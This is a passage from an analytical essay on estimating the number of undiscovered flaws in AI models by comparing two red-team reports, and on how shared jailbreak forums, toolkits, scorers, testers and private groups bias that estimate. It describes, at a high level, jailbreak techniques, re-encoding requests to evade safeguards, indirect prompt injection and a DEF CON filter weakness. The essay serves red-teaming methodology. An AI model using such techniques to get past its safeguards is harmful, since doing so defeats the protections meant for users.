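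A member of a professional team said the team had first attacked machine-learning systems using an academic framework. For language models, it started again and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing in the last six months", building a new set of tools as it went. Inie and colleagues take this to mean that professionals relied on Twitter to build their collections. But the team may only have copied the Twitter users' trial-and-error method and written its own prompts. That would still make some duplicates more likely, because people who experiment in the same way tend to find the same easy flaws, but it would leave no matching texts to trace.

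Inie and colleagues found their interviewees in a way that favours connected people. They were unlikely to start with someone who worked alone and posted nothing, and their interviewees were equally unlikely to suggest such a person. The study is good evidence that a community of testers shared ideas, but it can't show how many testers depended on that community. The researchers mostly avoid giving numbers for this kind of reason, and they describe their results as a snapshot of a time when formal red teams for language models barely existed.

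*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or use datasets of adversarial prompts. One had become interested after seeing Reddit users share conversations in which ChatGPT gave detailed responses about robbery. Another worked on a team that collected forum discussions as research data. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets, in some cases so that their results would be comparable with those of earlier papers. Two had drawn harmful requests from the same benchmark.

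People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its categories of harm. Two teams that start from the same benchmark may therefore look for the same kinds of harmful output, even if they use different techniques to get it. The figure of ten in 22 doesn't measure how common reuse is, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues deliberately invited similar numbers of people who made datasets and people who reused them. Fifteen of the interviewees were PhD students and only three worked in industry. At least some of the interviews are older than the publication date suggests, since one interviewee said that the field had begun in late 2022 and was about a year and a half old.

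The evidence about hired testers is indirect. Anthropic invited 405 outsiders to test a new safeguard by attacking it. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), most of them said they already had jailbreaking experience, and some were full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting security flaws. People with that background probably know many of the public jailbreak techniques before they start, but the application form asked only about their level of experience.

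Online communities were still producing jailbreak techniques in 2025. Between January and May, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 vulnerabilities for *PrompTrend* using software that monitored Reddit, Discord, Twitter and GitHub. They write that such techniques often circulate for weeks or months before they appear in formal security assessments, but their main example is a role-play jailbreak from ChatGPT's early days. None of these studies measures what share of a professional team's findings starts in public, so anyone comparing two reports has to work that out from the reports.

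### Testing before and after a technique becomes public

A public post can make two teams' findings overlap only if both teams could have seen it. Suppose the 50 easier flaws in the earlier model with 200 flaws all depend on one new technique. Before the technique is published, a team finds 10% of the 50 and 10% of the rest. Afterwards, a team finds 80% of the 50 and 10% of the rest, as in the earlier example.

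| When the teams test | First team's findings | Second team's findings | Expected duplicates | Two-list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both before publication | 20 | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| First before, second after | 20 | 55 | 5.5 | 200 |
| Both after publication | 55 | 55 | 33.5 | 90 |

In the middle row, the second team relies heavily on the public technique, but the estimate is still right on average, because the first team's list has no bias towards the 50 flaws that the technique exposes. (With only two expected duplicates, a real estimate in the first row would vary widely around 200.)

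Two teams are more likely to have been exposed to a technique if they tested after it became public. If they tested at different times, analysts should compare the publication date with the dates of the earlier test. The published technique could have guided both teams if both started after it appeared, but not if the earlier team had finished before it appeared anywhere. If it appeared while the earlier team was still working, only the dates of that team's individual findings can show whether it could have guided both.

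Publication is often gradual, as with the cluster that stayed on Discord for 109 days. If both teams had testers on that server, both were exposed to the technique, even though a search of public websites would suggest that they had tested before it was known. One of the first team's testers may also have published the technique. If the second team then used it, both lists are biased towards the same flaws, even though the first team worked on its own. The developer may also block a technique once it is public.

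When a new model is released, both teams can already use everything people have posted about older models. It is less clear how much of that material still works. In Shen and colleagues' tests, jailbreaks that people had written for ChatGPT worked well on other models, and the best succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on each of four. Gasmi and colleagues tested nine commercial models in 2025 and found that attacks transferred between models only to a limited extent. Old prompts may therefore expose fewer flaws in a current model than they once did, but two teams that try the same prompts on the same model will still tend to find that the same ones work.

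### What dates, wording and citations can show

Dates are more useful for ruling out a source than for confirming one. If a post appeared after a team finished testing, it cannot have been the team's source, though the team may have seen an earlier private version. An earlier post could have been the source, but the team may never have read it. This comparison requires the dates of the testing itself, because the date on the report's cover may be months later. Using the cover date would make techniques published in between look as if they were already public during testing.

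When reports include prompts, their wording can give stronger evidence. The jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words). Two testers are very unlikely to write the same several hundred words independently, so a long matching passage almost certainly comes from a common source. The match doesn't show whether one team copied from the other or both copied from a forum. Short requests in everyday language can match by chance.

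Different wording is only weak evidence that two prompts have separate origins. Chen and colleagues grouped the texts from the game by similarity, and an assistant checked some of the results by eye. These included 30 pairs that the main threshold separated but a looser one would have joined. The assistant judged every pair to be edited versions of one text, and 73% of the pairs to use the same technique. A search for identical or nearly identical prompts will therefore miss some copies. Testers have a good reason to edit what they copy, because a developer may have blocked the best-known version.

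If two reports describe the same family of techniques, such as role play, that proves little. Yu and colleagues asked 92 people of varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks, and even inexperienced participants succeeded, so some techniques are apparently easy enough for people to discover for themselves. Inie and colleagues point out that later classifications of jailbreaks contain mostly the same categories as theirs, and they treat this as confirmation. But Yu and colleagues built one of those classifications from prompts on public forums, and Inie and colleagues had recruited the people most active in such places. The agreement may show that the categories cover most of what people can do, or only that both groups studied the same community. The same uncertainty applies when two red teams' reports match.

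A citation is the most direct evidence of where a prompt came from, but it may not lead back to the original source. If one team cites Yu and colleagues' collection and another cites Shen and colleagues', the prompts in question may still come from a single Reddit post. A reader has to trace each citation back to the earliest known version, and even that may not be the original. Chen and colleagues caution that the first recorded use of a text in their game does not establish who wrote it, even though they had a record of every attack.

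A team may have borrowed an idea even if its report cites no source. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised system for tracking their prompts or results, and several thought they should have one. One interviewee kept them partly in memory and partly in scattered notes. Testers who work this way may be unable to say where an idea came from, even when asked directly. Chen and colleagues put texts of uncertain origin in a separate category. Someone comparing two red-team reports should do the same with findings of uncertain origin, because counting them as original would make the teams look more independent than they were.

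## Tracing findings to common tools

Some red teams use toolkits, which are programs that send prepared prompts to a model and check its responses for failures. Two teams that run the same toolkit may report the same flaws even if their members read different forums and have never met. Toolkits can record every prompt they send, so their logs can sometimes show that the toolkit was the common source, whereas a tester may forget which forum post suggested a prompt.

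### How a toolkit works

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that the chipmaker Nvidia publishes for free. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar one from Microsoft. Both toolkits have the same four main parts, under different names.

| Part | What it does | Name in garak | Name in PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Holds ready-made test prompts and templates | Probes | Datasets |
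| Transformations | Reword or re-encode a prompt | Buffs | Converters |
| Connection | Sends prompts to the tested model and collects its responses | Generators | Targets |
| Scorer | Decides whether a response is a failure | Detectors | Scorers |

In a simple run, the toolkit puts a request that the model should refuse into a template from the library, sometimes transforms the text, and sends it to the model. The scorer then checks the response. A single garak test can send thousands of prompts this way. In more complex runs, a second language model writes the prompts and revises them after each response.

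The library has the most direct effect on overlap, because teams that run the same tests send the same prompts. Teams that use different toolkits may still send the same prompts. PyRIT's templates include jailbreaks from a public website that has since closed, and garak tests a well-known family of jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had documented on forums. Both toolkits also include some of the same published methods for generating jailbreaks automatically. A gap in a library affects every team that relies on it. In 2024, for example, all of garak's tests were in English.

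Transformations can lead two teams to the same flaw from different requests. Suppose one team asks for help with fraud and the other for help with burglary, and both use the toolkit to re-encode their requests in a form that the safeguards don't recognise. Under the rule that Li and colleagues suggest, the two prompts count as one finding if one fix would stop both.

The connection determines which parts of a system the teams can reach. Lopez Munoz and colleagues list eight connections, seven of which could send only text. Two teams using only those seven would both miss any flaw that appears only when a user uploads a picture. CSET (2024) says more generally that automated frameworks can handle only certain kinds of input and interaction. It adds that a framework can't determine which flaws testers should look for, so two teams with the same toolkit may still use it to look for quite different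 flaws.

Teams can also choose which tests to run and add their own. The garak toolkit includes a small language model that writes attacks. This model can learn from a team's successful attempts, which the toolkit stores locally, so two teams' copies may become less alike with use. But new copies start with the same training on a public dataset of conversations. Derczynski and colleagues warn that developers have used the same dataset to make their models safer, so attacks based on it may already be out of date.

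It is unclear how many red teams use these toolkits. Lopez Munoz and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), PyRIT let the team move from entirely manual testing to testing with automated support. But Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no single tool was widely used for testing language models. Anyone comparing two reports therefore needs to find out which tools each team used.

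Logs can show in detail which findings came from common tools. For every prompt, garak records the test it came from, the settings, the model's responses and the scorer's results. PyRIT stores each prompt before and after transformation, so two teams could discover that they had started from the same text even if the versions they sent look nothing alike. The toolkit's version, the tests and transformations the team selected, and the scorer are much more informative than the toolkit's name alone. Even complete logs can miss a tool's influence, because a tester may read a prompt in the toolkit's library and later type a version of it by hand.

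### What a shared scorer hides

When a toolkit sends thousands of prompts, nobody is likely to read every response, so a failure the scorer misses may never reach the report. Some of garak's scorers look for particular words in the response. Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge that such scorers detect only a single known problem and don't generalise to new ones. Other scorers are classifiers that another developer has trained to recognise one type of output, such as abusive language. A classifier for abusive language would pass a polite response that revealed someone's home address.

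Two teams that share a scorer can therefore miss the same failures even if they write their prompts independently. Suppose a model has 200 flaws and each team triggers half of them, but their scorer can detect only 100. Each team reports 50 flaws, of which 25 appear in both reports. The two-list estimate is 50 × 50 ÷ 25 = 100, which is the number of flaws the scorer can detect.

The two reports contain 75 different flaws, so 25 seem to remain unreported, but the true number is 125. The teams have already triggered 75 of those 125, and the responses are in their logs, but the scorer marked them as harmless.

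This error occurs because the scorer misses the same flaws for both teams. If it had missed half of all failures at random, each team would still have reported 50 flaws, but the expected number of duplicates would have been 12.5 and the estimate 200. Running a different scorer on the saved responses, or having people read a sample of the responses the first scorer passed, could show which kind of error occurred.

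A scorer can also mistake harmless responses for flaws. Suppose two teams search independently among 200 flaws that are equally easy to find, and each finds 40, with 8 in common. If the scorer also flags the same 10 harmless responses for both teams, and nobody checks them, each list grows to 50 and the overlap to 18. The estimated total then falls from 200 to 139.

Automatic checks can discard real findings. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had language models search a program's code for security holes and other defects, then review their own findings. They audited 12 of the models, re-examining 1,232 findings that the models had rejected, and judged 680 of them to be real. Many of these repeated defects that the same run had already reported. After removing the repeats, they calculated that the runs had kept 3,979 real findings and lost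 455, or about a tenth of the total. The audit did not measure how often two teams' checks would lose the same findings.

### Shared software at DEF CON

At the hacker convention DEF CON in August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to CSET, they all prompted the model through Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Safety Institute. This seems to be a clear case of a shared tool.

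In *To Err is AI*, the organisers McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) explain that Inspect supplied example code and a standard format for recording prompts and results. Most participants submitted their work through a web interface from the security company Dreadnode. They therefore shared a way of entering and recording prompts, but not necessarily a library of attacks. Such software does little to make two people try the same attack.

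Nevertheless, the vast majority of the 200 reports challenged what the model's documentation claimed about filtering harmful content, and most participants tried to get around the safeguards. McGregor and colleagues consider this typical of a DEF CON audience. A $50 reward that the organisers introduced for interesting single prompts also encouraged this, because participants found they could mass-produce jailbreaks to earn it. The organisers stopped paying it for jailbreaks at the end of the first day.

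The organisers had also connected the model to its safety filter in a way that made jailbreaks easier. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent the model a new prompt with an instruction to refuse, instead of blocking the response. Many of the reports reflected this weakness directly or indirectly. If replacing that mechanism would have stopped the attacks in several reports, those reports describe one finding. The participants encountered the same weakness because they were testing the same setup, and people using other software on that setup could have found it too.

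McGregor and colleagues found automatic scorers more confusing than useful, so a panel of people judged the reports, and the scorers had little influence on which ones succeeded. But a shared panel can have the same effect as a shared scorer. If the panel dismisses one type of failure as unimportant, that type disappears from every participant's list of accepted findings.

### Duplicate reports to the Linux kernel

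The best-documented case of people finding the same flaws with similar tools involves software bugs in the Linux kernel, not flaws in language models. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and its code is public. Its developers run a private mailing list for reports of security bugs, and in 2026 many of the people writing to it had used AI to search the code.

Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel developer who helps to handle the reports. Tarreau said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, perhaps ten a week over the past year, and five to ten a day since the beginning of 2026. Low-quality AI-generated reports accounted for the first increase, but most of the 2026 reports were correct. Duplicates, which he said had never happened before, were now arriving daily. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate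 AI-generated vulnerability reports* dates these comments to March.

The duplicates continued into May. In *Documentation*, an email discussion about the kernel's reporting rules, Tarreau (2026) wrote on 6 May that up to three reports of the same issue had arrived within two days. On 8 May, Tarreau estimated that there had been about one duplicate a day over the previous week.

On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, complained in a post of "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (GamingOnLinux, *Linux head says AI tools are great*, 2026). The developers had already changed their rules for reporting security bugs. Under *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance must treat it as public, because several researchers regularly find such bugs at once, "often on the same day". The developers kept this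 reasoning when they revised the guide in November (Pogorelec, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, 2026).

Torvalds's explanation is plausible, but nobody has published a count of how many reporters used each tool. Tarreau had earlier referred to people with "possibly slightly" different tools. If the only evidence that people used the same tools is that they found the same bugs, the case can't also be used to show that shared tools cause duplicates.

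Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel developer, offered a different explanation in the same email discussion. He believed that AI companies feed their models' output back into later versions, so that one person's discovery reaches other users. Such copying couldn't easily explain reports made on the same day, because a company would have to retrain its model between them.

Tarreau had also asked a model running on a personal computer to look for one class of bug in the kernel's networking code. Without any hint, it found a bug that had recently become public. If the bug was too recent to be in its training data, the model found it independently. This is only one bug, but it supports the simpler view that some bugs are easy for many models to find.

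The reporters could hardly have copied from the mailing list. Torvalds complained that they couldn't see each other's reports, which made the duplication worse. Shared tools could still have led them to search in similar ways.

### How many duplicates volume alone would produce

The list would have received more duplicates in 2026 even if everyone had searched independently. Suppose R reports arrive and each is equally likely to concern any of N bugs. There are R(R − 1) ÷ 2 ways to pair the reports, and each pair has a 1 in N chance of describing the same bug. The expected number of duplicate pairs is therefore

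R(R − 1) ÷ 2N

For large R this is close to R² ÷ 2N, so the number of duplicates grows with the square of the number of reports. Ten reports form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950.

On the most cautious reading of Tarreau's figures, the list went from three reports a week to five a day, or 35 a week. That nearly twelvefold increase would multiply the duplicates by about 136. An increase from two a week to ten a day would multiply them by 1,225. We should therefore expect the increase in volume alone to turn almost no duplicates into frequent ones.

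We can estimate roughly how frequent duplicates might be by assuming that there are 2,000 equally findable bugs and that a new report can duplicate any report from the previous 30 days. The Tom's Hardware headline *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* suggests this number of bugs.

| Reports | Expected duplicates of reports from the previous 30 days | Expected pairs on the same day |
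|---|---|---|
| 3 a week | About 1 a year | About 1 in 60 years |
| 5 a day | About 1 every 3 days | 1 every 200 days |
| 10 a day | 1.5 a day | 1 every 44 days |

Tarreau's figure of about one duplicate a day lies between the last two rows of the middle column, so volume could explain it without any shared tool. But both assumptions are guesses. Many of the 2,000 vulnerabilities would never have gone to the private list, and halving the pool would double every expected number of duplicates. The 30 days are based on Torvalds's remark that people kept reporting bugs that developers had fixed a week or a month earlier.

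The clusters are harder to explain. If 2,000 bugs were equally easy to find and ten reports came in each day, three reports of the same bug within two days would happen about once in 11 years. Either some bugs were much easier to find than others, or something led several people to the same bug at the same time.

The share of duplicates that arrive on the same day helps to separate these explanations because it doesn't depend on how many bugs there are to find. At ten reports a day, each day's reports form 45 pairs with one another and 3,000 pairs with reports from the previous 30 days, so about 1.5% of duplicates should arrive on the same day. If everyone used the same tool and it made a few bugs very easy to find, there would be more duplicates, but the same-day share would still be about 1.5% as long as those bugs stayed equally easy to find throughout.

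If same-day duplicates are common, something probably changed shortly before the reports. People may have tried a newly released model, which would be a common tool. But they could also have used different tools to scan newly added code, or seen the same public discussion of a related bug. Quick fixes would raise the share of same-day duplicates less. If developers fixed each bug within three days and reporters checked the latest code, duplicates could occur only during those three days, and about 13% would arrive on the same day as the original.

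Anthropic's Mythos model, the best-known new tool of the period, can't have started the duplicates, because Tarreau had described them as daily by 3 April, before the model was announced. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes a news report that links the increase in bug discoveries to the model's release in April, and the release may have contributed to the surge in May. A proper test of whether a tool caused the duplicates would need the date of every report and the name and version of the tool behind it. The developers have published only their impressions, and they may remember same-day duplicates best.

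By November Torvalds thought the situation might be starting to improve. One developer claimed that fixes in one part of the kernel were arriving faster than new reports. If people had been using similar tools, a fall in reports would show that they were running out of bugs those tools could find, but it would reveal little about other bugs.

Many people sent reports to the kernel list, but there was no record of everything each person had found, so nobody could calculate a two-list estimate from it the way they could from a pair of red-team reports.

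### Two runs of the same model

Tarreau had used shared tools to find bugs that others had missed, and wrote that the way a person interacts with the tool matters a lot and luck matters even more. Tarreau therefore wanted the rules to leave room for people whose work nobody else was likely to have repeated. But most people who reported bugs wrongly believed they had done something exceptional. Red teams may be just as wrong about how original their findings are, so their own opinion is weak evidence.

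Galea Curmi and Wilde measured the role of luck directly. They had 24 combinations of a language model and its supporting software search a real program's code for security flaws. Each searched the same version twice, generally with the same settings. The flaws were not public at the time, so the models could not have memorised published descriptions of them. After checking the results and merging duplicate reports, Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 separate flaws.

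They compared each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in at least one. The values ranged from 0.35 to 0.83, and most were close to 0.5. So even with the same model and code, typically only about half of the flaws found in either run appeared in both.

This supports Tarreau's point about luck, but it doesn't make the two-list estimate reliable. The formula gives totals between 22 and 178 when applied to the published counts for the 24 pairs of runs, all well below the 265 known flaws. The table shows four of the pairs.

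| Model | First run | Second run | Both runs | Jaccard index | Two-list estimate | Seemingly unseen | Known flaws that both runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 127 | 115 | 82 | 0.51 | 178 | 18 | 105 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91 | 82 | 62 | 0.56 | 120 | 9 | 154 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 19 | 23 | 19 | 0.83 | 23 | 0 | 242 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13 | 10 | 6 | 0.35 | 22 | 5 | 248 |

The second Gemma run found everything that the first had found and four more flaws. The estimate therefore implies that no flaws remain, although the other models found another 242. The problem is milder for GLM-5.3, which found the most flaws. Its two runs found 127 and 115 of the 265 flaws. If the runs had been independent, they would be expected to share about 55, but they shared 82. Luck affected which flaws each run found, but both tended to find flaws that the model was good at finding, and this positive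 covariance makes a two-list estimate too low.

The Jaccard index does not measure dependence, because it also rises when each search finds more flaws. Two independent teams have an expected index of about 0.05 if each finds 10% of all flaws, and about 0.67 if each finds 80%. An index of 0.5 between two red-team reports therefore doesn't by itself show whether the teams searched independently.

The study also supports Tarreau's view that how people use a tool matters. In a separate experiment, Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models either a minimal instruction to look for security holes or a long one with advice and a list of common flaws. The long instruction raised the average number of flaws found per run from 30.5 to 71.5 for GLM-5.1, but only from 80 to 86.5 for GPT-5.5. Adding information about how parts of the code were connected changed the types of flaw that models found, even when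 the total hardly changed. Two teams using the same model could therefore search differently if they gave it different instructions.

Changing the model helped too. The two runs of the most successful model together found only 160 of the 265 flaws, and 38 flaws were found by just one model. Galea Curmi and Wilde did not publish the overlap between different models, so readers can't tell from their figures how much the two-list estimate would improve if each team used a different model.

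All 24 combinations also shared a program that selected about 150 files for every model to examine, and every model received the same long instruction in the main comparison. A flaw that this process tended to hide would be missing from all the lists. The true total is probably above 265, since Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 65 further defects in other analyses, some of which may be security flaws.

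These results come from searches of source code and may not hold for prompts to a chatbot. A red team could measure the effect for its own toolkit by running the toolkit twice on the same model with the same settings. If the two runs differ about as much as two teams' reports do, the differences between the reports aren't evidence that the teams searched differently.

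## Tracing findings to shared people

Two reports from different organisations can draw on the same tester's work. Testers can take contracts from several clients, change employers between tests, or keep in touch with former colleagues. A toolkit's logs record the prompts and settings a team used, but not how the team came to choose them.

Two teams' lists can be dependent because one person contributed findings to both, or because members of the two teams share training, a former employer or a private chat group. An organisation that tests several developers' models and takes its methods from each developer to the next doesn't in itself make two lists dependent. A two-list estimate concerns the flaws in one model, and the organisation produces only one list for each model.

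### One person on both lists

In the earlier example, a model has 200 equally findable flaws, and two independent teams find 40 each, share 8 and get an estimate of 200. If one tester works for both teams and puts the same 10 findings on both lists, the other 30 findings on each list are independent draws from the remaining 190 flaws, so about 30 × 30 ÷ 190 = 4.7 of them match by chance. The total is then 14.7 duplicates, and the estimate falls to 40 × 40 ÷ 14.7, or about 109. The teams have found about 65 different flaws, so about 43 seem to remain, when the true number is about 135.

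| Findings the shared tester puts on both lists | Expected duplicates | Two-list estimate | Seemingly unseen | Actually unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 200 | 128 | 128 |
| 5 | 11.3 | 142 | 73 | 131 |
| 10 | 14.7 | 109 | 43 | 135 |
| 20 | 22.2 | 72 | 14 | 142 |

The error depends on how many findings the tester repeats, not on team size. One person on a team of twenty can almost halve the estimate if the same findings from that person make up a quarter of each team's list. A tester who starts a new search for the second team may repeat only some of the earlier findings, as in the row with five, but anyone who remembers a successful attack has good reason to try it again.

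If both reports list who made each finding, a reader can exclude the shared tester's 10. The remaining findings give an estimate of 30 × 30 ÷ 4.7, or about 190, and adding the 10 back gives the true total of 200. A list of team members would show that the teams shared a tester, but not which findings to exclude.

### A small pool of productive testers

Two teams are more likely to share a tester if both recruit from a small group. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task, such as an email or a web page. After the organisers removed exact repeats, 271,588 attempts remained, of which 8,648 had succeeded. The top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of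 both the attempts and the successes.

That is an average of roughly 150 successes for each of the 50 and two or three for each of the other 414. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. But the two percentages are equal, which suggests that effort mattered at least as much as skill. If the same 50 people led in both attempts and successes, both they and the other 414 succeeded in about 3% of their attempts.

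Whatever the reason, a recruiter looking for people with many successes would find few. Suppose two red teams each hire ten of the participants, and neither excludes people who work for the other. If both choose at random from all 464, they have about a 20% chance of sharing at least one person. If both choose at random from the top 50, the chance is about 92%, and they share two people on average. The calculation fits freelancers better than permanent staff, whose contracts may forbid working for both teams.

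Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked in at least three of the 41 scenarios with minimal changes to the text. They found five groups of such attacks, and in four of them a single participant had written every attack. The largest group, which used a simulation as its pretext, contained 63 attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If its author joined two red teams that tested one of those models, the technique would probably appear in both reports.

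Even so, the 63 attacks might count as only one finding on each list, and the competition's figures don't show what share of a red team's distinct findings would come from its most productive members.

### Shared background and private channels

Nine participants contributed to the fifth group of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues caution that participants may have written similar texts because they were familiar with the same known techniques. Former colleagues, or people who took the same training course, could likewise write similar attacks while working on separate red teams, without discussing the model they were testing.

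Testers can also exchange techniques in private. Inie and colleagues mention an invitation-only group on Slack, a workplace chat service, whose members were all professional red teamers from different employers. Their interviewees worked for Microsoft, Google, Robust Intelligence and Scale AI, among others, but the researchers don't link particular companies to the group. They also don't say how many people belonged or what members told each other. The study is therefore evidence that a channel between professional teams existed, but it doesn't show whether any particular findings passed through it.

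A private group that both teams belong to could distort the estimate a lot, even if its techniques expose few of the flaws. Suppose two teams have members in a group whose techniques expose 20 of a model's 200 flaws. Each team finds 16 of those 20 and 24 of the other 180, again 40 in total. The expected number of duplicates is 80% × 80% × 20 = 12.8 among the 20 flaws and 24 × 24 ÷ 180 = 3.2 among the rest. With 16 duplicates, the estimate is 100, half the true total.

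A reader might find no sign of this in the two reports. No tester appears on both teams, and a search of public forums would find no earlier post with matching text. The reader would have to ask the testers which private groups they belonged to.

Datasets can circulate privately too. The competition's organisers gave the full data to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. If the two institutes later tested the same model, both could start from the same thousands of successful attacks. They have tested the same model before. In its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI named both among the outside organisations that had worked with it on testing o3.

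### One evaluator for several developers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now has staff working with two competing developers. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

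METR has carried methods between developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks of misaligned AI agents. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it asked the company to update its answers to key parts of the questionnaire from that exercise. This work is broader than a red team's search for jailbreaks, and FAR.AI, another nonprofit, is a closer example. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models before release for many leading developers and has personal contacts at others.

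Suppose one of these organisations tests an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model with the same method and finds similar flaws in both. The flaws are in different models, so they are not duplicates, and putting the two lists into the formula would not estimate the number of flaws in either model. An estimate for the Anthropic model requires a second team that tested the same model. If that team has different people and different sources of ideas, the organisation's work on the OpenAI model doesn't bias the estimate.

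Testing one model can indirectly affect which flaws evaluators find in another, because some attacks carry over well. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on every model. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to attack, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An evaluator who moves from a well-defended model to a weaker one may therefore already have many attacks that work. Two evaluators who had discovered some of the same attacks on the well-defended model would tend to report the same flaws in the weaker one.

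Close contact between an evaluator and a developer links the two lists more directly, at least when one of them comes from the developer's own red team. Anthropic wants to close the gap between what evaluators and the company itself understand about a company's systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan to let METR see monitoring records from its largest reinforcement-learning run and to let assessors talk to the staff responsible for the work. An evaluator who knows what the internal team has found can no longer search independently of it. This may increase the overlap between the lists or reduce it, since OpenAI wants METR to look for failures that its existing tests and monitors may have missed.

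Anthropic says that evaluators must be independent, for example by holding no equity in the company. This requirement addresses conflicts of interest, but it does not ensure that evaluators' findings are statistically independent of the internal team's. An impartial evaluator who has heard where the internal team looked can still find the same flaws.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence standards for accountants. For an overlap estimate, it matters most whether these people discussed what to test or what they had found. Sharing a building gives them the opportunity, but it isn't evidence that they did.

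### The case for sharing, and what to ask

There are good reasons to use the same evaluators repeatedly. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong, as well as independence. Few people have that expertise, so a rule against working for more than one developer would leave some models without expert evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, also considers evaluators' expertise important, along with repeatable tests. If each developer hired a different evaluator with its own tests, readers couldn't tell whether a difference between two reports came from the models or from the tests.

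Red teams also have a reason to exchange ideas. After Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic as saying that no single research team can explore every productive idea for an evaluation.

The same people need not supply both lists for one model. A developer can hire METR or FAR.AI to apply the methods they use elsewhere, and hire a second team with no connection to them. Scarce experts are most useful on a second team if they look for something new. In the worked example, the shared tester's 10 findings added no new flaws when they appeared on the second list. A replacement who found only five flaws, working independently of the first team, would have raised the expected number of different flaws from about 65 to 68.

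Someone with two reports on the same model should ask both teams for the following facts.

| Staffing fact | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| A code for each tester, including contractors, that is the same in both reports | Whether anyone worked for both teams |
| The tester's code and the date for every finding | How many duplicates come from a shared tester |
| Testers' previous red teams and training programmes | Whether different testers learned the same methods |
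| Private groups and unpublished datasets that testers used | Whether the teams had a common source that the public can't see |
| Any results from the other team or the developer that testers saw before they finished | Whether findings could have passed between the lists |
| Other models that each organisation had tested, and the attacks it reused | Whether both teams brought attacks from the same earlier work |

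Codes can replace names because the reader needs to know only whether two findings came from the same person. Confidentiality agreements may still restrict even coded disclosures. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that non-disclosure agreements also cover everything testers submit to Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

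Newer arrangements leave more room for disclosure. OpenAI has agreed to let its assessors from Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The disclosures could reveal that a tester had worked for the other team. A cooling-off period would improve the estimate less, because testers who wait before joining the other team still remember which attacks worked.

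## What makes duplicates rarer

Shared sources, tools and people tend to increase the number of duplicates. Other features of a test reduce it, including how the developer divides up the work, what it pays for and when it fixes flaws. Two teams can therefore have few findings in common even if both took most of their ideas from the same forum.

Two lists are negatively dependent if the flaws on one are less likely than other flaws to appear on the second. The odds ratio θ is then below 1, and the two-list estimate is too high. This is usually safer than an estimate that is too low, but it can also hide an underestimate.

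### Different areas

Suppose a model has 200 flaws, half of them in its answers about dangerous chemicals and half in its handling of personal data. The developer assigns one area to each of two teams. Each team finds 36% of the flaws in its own area and 4% of those in the other, so each finds 40 in total. The expected number of duplicates is 36% × 4% × 100 in each area, or about 2.9 altogether, and the estimated number of flaws in the model is 40 × 40 ÷ 2.9, or roughly 550.

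If both teams kept strictly to their own areas, there would be no duplicates. Chapman's version of the formula would then give an estimate of 41 × 41 ÷ 1 − 1 = 1,680 flaws, whether the model had 100 or 10,000.

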